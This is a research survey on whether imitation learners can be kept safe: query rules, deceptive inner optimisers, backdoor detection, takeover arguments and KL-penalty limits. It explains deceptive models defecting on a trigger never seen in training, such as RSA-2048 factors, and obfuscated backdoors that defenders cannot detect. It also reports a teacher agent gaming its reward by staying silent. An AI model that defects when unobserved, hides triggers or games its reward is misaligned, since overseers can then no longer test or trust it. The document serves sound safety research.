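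These are unintentional errors on tests, and models may share some of them because the wrong answer looks plausible. The figures don't measure how often treacherous policies would defect together, but they make it hard to treat agreement among similar networks as independent confirmation. An ensemble trained on one person's demonstrations would probably be more uniform than models from competing companies.

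Robotics researchers used ensembles to decide when to query the demonstrator before ensembles came up in the debate about inner optimisers. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) lets the imitator act only when its networks' proposals vary little and are close to the demonstrator's action. It was safer than earlier methods on two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot. The comparison requires the demonstrator to supply an action at every step, so it helps during training but doesn't show when a finished imitator can safely act alone.

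A later experiment shows how a network's uncertainty can fail to warn of a mistake. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Danesh and colleagues used a video game in which agents tend to learn the wrong goal, because the coin they should collect is always at the end of the level during training. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent runs past it. Letting the agent ask a mentor for help improved its performance, but when the decision to ask was based on its internal state, it asked only after it had made the mistake. The internal state didn't seem to represent the coin at all.

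In another of Kosoy's proposals, the builder creates disagreement deliberately. For each prediction, the builder trains a second network that fits the same data but has to make the opposite prediction, then compares how long the two networks took to train or how large their parameters are. At the tenth invoice, the second network would have to match all nine earlier payments and refuse the transfer. If that is about as easy as matching them and agreeing to the transfer, the learner should query.

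The proposal addresses correlated errors, but it requires a new training run for every decision. The builder also has to define "about as easy". Mingard and colleagues note that large networks can memorise randomly labelled images with only moderately more computation than correctly labelled ones need. The builder will therefore nearly always find some network that gives the opposite answer. The permitted difference in difficulty would then play the role of α, and nobody has worked out how to set it.

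### What clean tests can establish

A builder with only one network can at least test it. If the network fails with probability p in each trial, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so passing all n trials shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Bounding the rate at one in a thousand therefore takes about three thousand trials without a failure, and bounding it at one in a billion takes about three billion. Kosoy described this kind of requirement as prohibitive but not exponentially so.

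The bound applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. To meet this condition, she proposed training and testing the network on a huge variety of artificial worlds, drawn from a prior that favours simple ones. The network would learn how to predict safely in general, and would meet the real world only afterwards. In each artificial world the builder knows the true probabilities, and can reward a prediction with

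1 − (1 − c) × max (pᵢ + s)/(qᵢ + s),

where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to outcome i, qᵢ is the true probability, c and s are constants between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over all outcomes. A query earns 0. Take c = 0.5 and a very small s. An exact prediction earns 0.5. If the network gives a probability of 1% to something whose true probability is 0.1%, it earns 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4. It should therefore make a prediction only if it overstates no outcome by more than a factor of two, and otherwise query. Kosoy thought this particular formula probably wasn't quite right, but expected something like it to work.

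Hubinger answered that a policy can make its defection depend on a signal that never occurs in training. RSA-2048 is a published number of 617 digits, the product of two primes that nobody has found. A policy could behave perfectly until it sees the two factors. It can check them by multiplying, but the testers can't construct an input that contains them, even by searching for the worst possible input. Three billion clean trials don't show how this policy will behave after somebody factors the number.

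Kosoy replied that a network in her scheme couldn't use such a signal to tell training from deployment, because the real world would be one more draw from the same prior. Hubinger thought no competitive system could meet this condition. A useful system needs text from the internet or contact with the world, and either can reveal the year, whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, and how closely people are watching.

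Kosoy and Hubinger got closer to agreement when Kosoy identified realisability as the assumption she was relying on. In her scheme, this means that the real world has a reasonable probability under the prior that generates the artificial worlds. Hubinger agreed that the difficulty lies in this assumption, but seriously doubted that it would hold in practice.

If the real world has probability v under the prior, the overall failure rate is at least v times the real-world failure rate. So n clean trials bound the real-world failure rate at 3/(n × v). If v is one in a million, the builder needs 300 million clean trials to bound that rate at 1%.

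They also disagreed about whether training would find the safe predictor. Kosoy argued that when a malign predictor gives a false answer on purpose, the knowledge that the answer is false is somewhere inside it. A training process powerful enough to find this predictor should then also be able to find one that uses the same knowledge to abstain. Hubinger responded with a model of two planners that are identical except for their goals:

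K(M_aligned) − K(M_deceptive) ≈ K(U_aligned) − K(U_deceptive).

K is the length of the shortest description, M is a planner and U is its goal. Almost any goal U_deceptive leads to good behaviour in training, because the planner behaves well in order to pursue the goal later. The builder can therefore expect some U_deceptive to have a very short description, while the description of U_aligned has to include everything that training rewards. Kosoy thought the model explained why networks go wrong when conditions change after training, and she had never disputed that they do. Her scheme assumes that conditions don't change in this way, and the reward she proposed has a short description.

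### Which hidden triggers can a defender detect?

A tester who can't produce the signal may still be able to recognise it when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game between an attacker and a defender. A backdoor is a change that makes a function behave differently on a special input, the trigger. The game uses functions that answer yes or no, all from a known class:

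1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, f*, that differs from f at x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to tell which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can run it on other inputs. If the defender flags the input, the system can query a person instead of acting. Christiano and colleagues ask for detection on a particular input because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) had shown that a backdoor can be undetectable to a defender who has only the function.

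The trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has committed to f, so that the attacker cannot choose it. Otherwise, consider the class of functions that return yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that returns yes only on the trigger, and an f* that returns yes only on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, the function's special input and the input under examination would be two unrelated random draws, so the defender could only guess.

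With unlimited computing power, the defender's best possible probability of winning is the larger of 1/2 and 1 minus a constant multiple of d × ε, where d is the VC dimension of the class. So the defender can almost always win if ε is far smaller than 1/d.

A small d helps the defender, as shown by the class of rules that approve every invoice below some limit, where d is 1. To change the answer for one invoice, the attacker has to move the limit past it, which also changes the answer for every invoice in between. With ε = 0.001, this is allowed only if the trigger is among the 0.2% of invoices closest to the limit, and a randomly drawn trigger rarely is. A class with a large d can produce every pattern of answers on some set of d inputs, so the attacker can use just those inputs and change only the answer at the trigger, without changing any other answer that the defender could notice.

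The defender's method resembles an ensemble. It runs the suspect function on a random sample of inputs, trains a new function on the outputs, and uses the new function to predict the output for the input being checked. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's output. In the proof, the probability of losing is at most about 15 × d × ε, plus a term that becomes negligible with more repetitions. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the first term is 1.5%.

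Rare defections, which ordinary testing misses, are the easiest for this method to catch. But neural networks can have a very large VC dimension, d. For d = 10⁸, the proof guarantees a 99% chance of winning only if f and f* differ on fewer than one input in 150 billion, and each sample would need about 30 billion inputs. The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time.

With limited computing, the results depend on the class:

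- If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defender exists, because it can use that algorithm in the method above.
- For decision trees of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to evaluate the tree once.
- For Boolean circuits of moderate size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, given standard cryptographic assumptions.

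A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The defender flags any input that ends at an unusually deep leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. If the trigger reaches depth a in f and depth b in f*, the two trees give different answers on every input that reaches the same two leaves, which is at least a share 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs. The trees can differ on at most a share ε of inputs, so if ε is 2^(−50) and a is below 20, b must be above 30 and the defender flags the trigger.

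The result for circuits uses obfuscation, which rewrites a circuit so that no efficient procedure can tell it from any other rewritten circuit of about the same size with the same behaviour. The attacker's f uses a secret key to compute answers that look random. To make f*, the attacker removes the information about the trigger from the key, writes the opposite answer for that one input into the circuit, and obfuscates the whole circuit. The defender can read every gate, but can't efficiently tell whether the answer at the trigger was changed. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defender exists for circuits with only a few layers.

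They intend the backdoor as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which f is a cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one, and x* is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. They say the analogy fails in that the game's attack has to work for a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model can use any signal as its trigger. The method of retraining and voting may succeed only because of this restriction. It is also an odd remedy for deceptive alignment, since a similar learning process produced the deceptive model.

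Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences that examine how a function computes its answer, as the depth check does. If a deceptive model contains a mechanism for inferring whether it is still in training, a defender might notice when that mechanism behaves unusually. But looking for rare patterns isn't enough, because Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a much simpler one on a single input, even though each of its gates receives each possible pattern at least one-eighth of the time on random inputs.

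Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but Christiano and colleagues think it could easily produce networks that are obscure in a looser sense. The builder's one advantage over the defender in the game is access to the training data and the whole training process. In the circuit example, anyone with the original secret key could detect the trigger at once by computing what f would have answered. It is not known whether the records of a training run can serve a similar purpose.

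## Whether ordinary imitation learning needs the safeguard

Nobody has a practical way to run the agreement rule on large neural networks, so it matters whether an imitator without it would be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter (2025), who had both also worked on the agreement rule, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction.

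### A good imitator does what people do

Their basic argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they had. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore imitate humans very badly. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it probably won't do this.

This is a judgement about likelihood, not a theorem. Under the agreement rule, the query mechanism protects against the consequences when the learner is badly wrong about the demonstrator, as it may be. Without that mechanism, safety depends on the premise that an advanced imitator imitates well. The premise has to hold even in situations unlike any training example, because an opportunity to take over would be such a situation. Accuracy on past examples can't establish this, since a treacherous policy is accurate on all of them.

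The premise therefore depends on treacherous policies having little combined weight. If they all defect at the same step, a learner that averages its candidates follows them with a probability equal to that weight, which was 90% in the payments example. If the weight is one in a million, the risk at that step is also one in a million, even if the learner makes no queries.

The historical part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because no human has ever been able to control humanity. We therefore can't infer from history what people would do with the opportunity. A fast imitator running as a million copies might have abilities that none of its demonstrators had. The part about extinction is stronger, because few people would want their own families dead however powerful they became.

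*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Cohen co-wrote, is less reassuring about imitation in general. People have goals and aren't always benign, and a system that imitates them may act faster and on a larger scale than they can. Its operators can't foresee every context, or every persona that a context might bring out, so ensuring good behaviour in all contexts is still an open problem. The two papers are compatible, because a system can do a lot of harm without causing extinction.

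Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six arguments that an advanced imitator would take over. Three of them don't require a candidate that is hostile from the start:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that whatever makes those decisions has a goal, which control over humanity would serve. Cohen and Hutter answer that these decisions have only ever had visible effects inside the computation. A model of consequences that stops there explains all past experience, and it is much simpler than one that includes effects on Earth.
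- In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate a person's planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine only returns a plan. If it works out which emails would get some computers built, nothing has yet sent the emails.
- Gwern Branwen's 2022 story has an imitator that takes itself for a superintelligence in a story and continues accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an accurate prediction of their text won't contain a working plan.

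The answer about emails is less reassuring if the imitator controls a real keyboard. Its keystrokes then have effects, so safety depends again on the basic premise that the imitator chooses the keystrokes a person would.

### A hypothesis that takes over from within

The other three arguments concern inner optimisers more directly. One is Christiano's argument about malign simplicity priors, in which intelligent beings elsewhere produce data like ours and later insert a well-timed mistake. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers it only possible that this applies to the advanced systems people will build. They compare three explanations of a record of human actions:

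1. Earth works in a certain way, and the record comes from a certain place on it.
2. The record comes from a world drawn at random from those that are important and exploitable. The explanation then has to specify which world, and where in it.
3. Intelligent beings draw a world in that same way and broadcast a record from it. The explanation has to specify the same details as the second, and also the beings.

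Cohen and Hutter think the second explanation is much simpler than the third, and it involves nobody with a reason to insert mistakes. The beings would also have to carry out a resource-intensive scheme without ever being able to verify that it worked. They also gain no advantage in specifying where the data come from, because they have to find the right place by luck.

The answer's weak point is its claim that the second explanation is simpler. Christiano had already told Cohen that a program can be shorter than something it generates. Suppose a direct definition of "important and exploitable" takes 1,000 bits, while a simple universe whose inhabitants work out the definition and act on it takes 600. The third explanation would then have 2^400 times the weight of the second. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. So the answer provides an alternative to the malign explanation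 but doesn't show that the alternative has more weight.

Cohen and Hutter add that if the third explanation were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives. Kosoy had made a similar argument in the 2021 discussion and later withdrew it.

### Whether optimal behaviour is simpler than human behaviour

David Krueger's 2019 argument does not depend on hostile beings. "Achieve X" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations might learn the first from human examples and then pursue X by seizing every available resource.

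Cohen and Hutter have a convincing answer for a policy that is optimal everywhere. If acting optimally includes taking over the world as a precaution, no human has ever acted optimally, and this is clear from the data. Even in a modest task, an optimal candidate assigns probability zero to every human error, so the demonstrator's first error eliminates that candidate. A builder couldn't avoid this by collecting only optimal actions, because people generally can't recognise which actions are optimal.

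That leaves candidates that act like a person in most contexts and optimally in a few. Cohen and Hutter call such a model "curiously cumbersome", since it has to describe people and then list exceptions. It is effectively an edited copy of π^d, and if the exceptions take 300 bits to describe, its weight is negligible for a learner that draws its actions from the weighted average. However, reward training searches for such exceptions and could still make use of the model.

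### Deceptive alignment in an imitator

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) ranks deceptive alignment as the most concerning risk, but Cohen and Hutter think it is unlikely in an imitator. They point out that Hubinger and colleagues' examples involve agents trained by reinforcement learning. A claim about imitators therefore needs a separate argument, and they see two faults in that argument.

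The first fault concerns the inner optimiser's beliefs. It would have to believe that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its outputs in training change its parameters, and that its outputs after training will affect the world. Cohen and Hutter accept that a good predictor of people needs to know a lot about the world. But training selects an inner optimiser only for helping to produce the next prediction. It can do that by treating its environment as a computation that ends with the prediction, without any view about which part of the world it is.

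This argument only covers what training requires, and training can produce more than that. Text on the internet describes how people train and deploy neural networks. In deployment, an imitator's input also includes replies to its own earlier outputs, so it is no longer true that it has never seen its outputs affect the world. This is also untrue of the imitator in the agreement-rule theorems, which acts and learns in a single unbroken run. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, lists evidence that some models can tell when they are being evaluated among several worrying findings. But the models studied this way have usually had more than imitation training, so the evidence doesn't settle what a pure imitator would believe.

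The second fault is that training should remove the inner optimiser. Some component of the network has to compute what a person would do, and until the inner optimiser defects, it only approves that component's answer every time. A constant "yes" would work equally well. The inner optimiser's parameters would be more useful for something else, such as spotting exceptions, so gradient descent should gradually convert them. The inner optimiser can't prevent this, because its only safe choice is to approve, and that gives it no control over the many small changes each training step makes.

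Christiano's argument about the smallest circuit used the same idea, and the same difficulty arises here, because the reasoning about goals may be hard to separate from the reasoning that predicts people. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists behind recordings, then loses the second skill when training continues on pictures alone. But they say that the argument isn't conclusive, and that networks which reuse the same parameters in several places complicate it.

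Another reply is that gradient descent might produce a rough planner before an accurate model of a person. Training can then reduce the error by making the planner's goals more human or by making the planner better at predicting what people do. In the second case, the goals stop affecting the output, so the training examples no longer push them in any particular direction. The goals may still erode as training repurposes the parameters that encode them, but nobody has shown how fast.

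This second argument doesn't apply to a Bayesian learner with a fixed candidate class. Learning changes the candidates' weights but not the candidates themselves, so it can't erode a treacherous policy in Π. Only the arguments about simplicity and beliefs still apply to that learner, and both concern how much prior weight treacherous policies have.

### Adding reward to an imitator

Cohen and Hutter recommend that regulators treat imitators differently from long-term planning agents, which they consider a serious extinction risk. A developer who accepts this could build only imitators. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* proposes building a faithful simulation of a person and running it faster as computers improve, to get an alignment researcher one can trust. The proposal still requires a safe way for the simulation to improve itself.

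Bengio and colleagues describe how developers first train leading systems to imitate human text, and then use methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which reward outputs for their effect on whoever rates them. Arguments about models trained only by imitation therefore don't cover these systems.

Developers usually penalise the agent for moving too far from the imitator it started as, which they call the base policy. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier, taken between the agent and the base policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. If the agent always takes an action to which the base policy gives probability q, the divergence is log(1/q). A divergence of 10 nats is therefore enough to make certain an action that had one chance in 22,026 under the base policy, and 20 nats is enough for an action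 that had one chance in 485 million.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that this penalty may not keep the agent close to the demonstrator. The agent's divergence from the demonstrator can be large even when both have small divergences from the imitator. Suppose the demonstrator never transfers a firm's savings, but the imitator, being unsure, gives the transfer a probability of 0.1%. The demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, and an agent identical to the imitator has a divergence of zero from it. But that agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite, because it might make the transfer and she never would.

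Their main theorem shows how much an agent can gain from this uncertainty. It assumes a Bayesian imitator over all computable models, with shorter programs weighted more heavily, and an event E that has never happened before. Once E happens, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator. The proof uses edited copies again:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy whose expected reward exceeds some target v just below the maximum.
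2. For every candidate, make a copy that behaves identically until E and follows the program's policy afterwards. The copy is also in the class.
3. If the addition takes Δ bits, the copy starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. The two make identical predictions until E, so the ratio hasn't changed when E arrives.
4. The copies together therefore hold at least about 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's weight. Switching to the reward-seeking policy costs the agent at most about Δ bits of divergence.

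The addition Δ is a small constant plus the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the reward function, the event E, and the product of v and the probability that the imitator gave to the whole history. The choice of v is flexible enough to make this product a power of two, which keeps its description short. If the imitator gave the history a probability of around 2^(−1,000,000,000), writing down the exponent takes some 30 bits, plus a few for the notation.

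The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. With more experience, the simplest description of an event yet to occur gets longer, but only very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

An exception that is harmless in a pure imitator can be dangerous once an agent searches for reward. Making the 300-bit exception certain takes only 208 nats, or about 0.02 nats per action over 10,000 actions, which a developer who watched only the average might not notice. Whether the result is harmful depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with cases where an agent can get nearly the maximum reward only by doing something like seizing control of the reward itself.

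Limiting total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves from some actions to others, can be worse than using a Kullback–Leibler penalty. If the limit is 5%, the agent can move 5% of the probability to the action with the highest reward, even if the demonstrator would never take that action and the imitator copies her perfectly. The Kullback–Leibler penalty is at least infinite for that move when the base policy gives the action probability zero.

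### The silent teacher

The theorem concerns an ideal learner that nobody can run, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model that had not yet had any reward training. An agent built on the model plays a teacher in a conversation of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the unmodified model plays the student. A separate program rates how positive each student reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and the teacher receives that rating as its reward.

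The researchers had trouble setting the usual per-token penalty, so they instead gave the agent a fixed budget of divergence for the whole conversation and designed the network so that it couldn't exceed this budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then says nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Empty exchanges are short, so many of them fit into one conversation, and the agent changed from double to single line spacing to fit in more. It used much of its 20 nats at the start to switch to silence. Staying silent then used few nats, because a language model assigns high probability to a pattern continuing. With 10 nats, the agent used almost all of them on the same switch, but succeeded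 only part of the time.

The researchers asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare transcripts. It judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of pairs, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. It preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent in 82.3%. The effect didn't weaken in longer conversations with the same total divergence budget. The 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence instead of the average per token.

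They also argue that human teachers behave like this in fewer than one conversation in 22,000, which would put the 10-nat agent further from the people than from the model. They didn't inspect the training data, so this figure is a guess, and the internet does contain blank forms and broken transcripts. They acknowledge that the experiment leaves one step of the theory untested. In the theory, the agent finds a policy that is simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment does show that a small budget can produce a lasting change in behaviour.

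### Caution about what the demonstrator might never do

The proposed repair is to build the base policy from the agreement rule's minimum instead of the average over candidates. While π^d is in the top set, the minimum is never higher than the demonstrator's probability, so an agent's divergence from this base policy is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. Any limit on the first therefore also limits the second.

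In the payments example, suppose treacherous candidates have a combined weight of 0.001 and all propose the transfer. An imitator that averages the candidates gives the transfer probability 0.001, so an agent can make the transfer certain with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator. Suppose the imitator instead takes the minimum probability across the top set. π^d gives the transfer probability zero, so as long as π^d is in the top set, the minimum is also zero, and any agent with a nonzero chance of making the transfer has infinite KL divergence from the imitator.

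The agent may still make the demonstrator's rare actions more likely. If she sends a payment to the wrong account once in 100,000 invoices, an agent that profits from the mistake can make it certain on one invoice of its choosing, using 11.5 nats. Like the agreement rule, this repair therefore works best against actions she would never take.

Disagreement in the top set also restricts what the agent can do. If every action has zero probability under at least one candidate, the agent can't take any action. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, and suggest that it then ask a person for help. Giving interrupted runs no reward would encourage it to act where it can. They accept that staying close to a human policy may also limit how far the agent can surpass people.

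The repair still requires a way to find the candidates. Cohen and colleagues say it needs new ideas before anyone can run it on a language model, and they report no experiments. An ensemble might be a step towards it, but they are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant candidates.

### Curated data instead of reward

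Another response is to avoid reward training and put the desired behaviour into the data the model imitates. Roger Dearnaley suggested in *The Best Way to Align an LLM* (2025) that this might solve inner alignment for language models. Developers would pretrain a model on many labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, then ask it to generate only the good kind. He argued that reinforcement learning is adversarial because the learner searches for any flaw in its ratings. Ordinary prediction gives the learner no such incentive, so data that are 99% good should lead to behaviour that is about 99% good.

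He thought people could build reliable systems even from models that are right 90% of the time, for instance by majority vote. A vote among three such models would be right 97.2% of the time if their errors were independent. If they all err on the same questions, the vote is still right only 90% of the time. Evidence on language models' shared errors suggests that independence is a poor assumption.

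His evidence came mainly from *Safety Pretraining* by Maini, Goyal and colleagues, who measured how often attacks got a small model to produce harmful output. A reader drew attention to what happened when further training on harmless mathematics problems followed the safety training:

| Model | Before safety fine-tuning | After it | After further harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
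| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with filtered output | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Safety pretraining did better at every stage. But the harmless training returned the attack rate to 72–88% of its original value in all three rows, so the reader thought most of the benefit came from a lower starting point rather than greater robustness. Dearnaley agreed that the paper's wording was debatable, but still found the results persuasive.

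Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects powerful AI to need reinforcement learning, objected that people want systems that can invent a new kind of business and run it for years, and no dataset contains examples of plans that nobody has thought of. If only reinforcement learning can produce such abilities, avoiding it means not building those systems, which he wouldn't call a solution to inner alignment. Dearnaley answered that developers could use the same ratings to label examples and train on those. Byrnes replied that the examples themselves are missing.

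Other readers doubted that good training data determine how a model behaves outside that data. One pointed out that prompting a model to act as a capable agent already takes it far from its training text, and that a few poisoned documents can have a disproportionate effect. Another, Seth, worried more about agents that keep learning, because one with harmless initial goals might conclude that it has to hide its plans from its user to make the user money.

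A more abstract reply is a thought experiment in which every program that fits into a gigabyte plays Go against every other, from every position, until only perfect players remain. Picking one of the survivors may still be unsafe, because some could be planners that play perfectly in order to be picked. Since the training task scores all winning moves equally, such a planner could choose between two of them for its own ends, such as spelling out a message to whoever is watching.

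Dearnaley made the title of *The Best Way to Align an LLM* more tentative after a reader objected that "solved" should mean robust even for a superintelligence. The central difficulty, which he had already conceded in a footnote, is that a model's goal might differ from the one its examples express and still produce the same behaviour throughout the training data.
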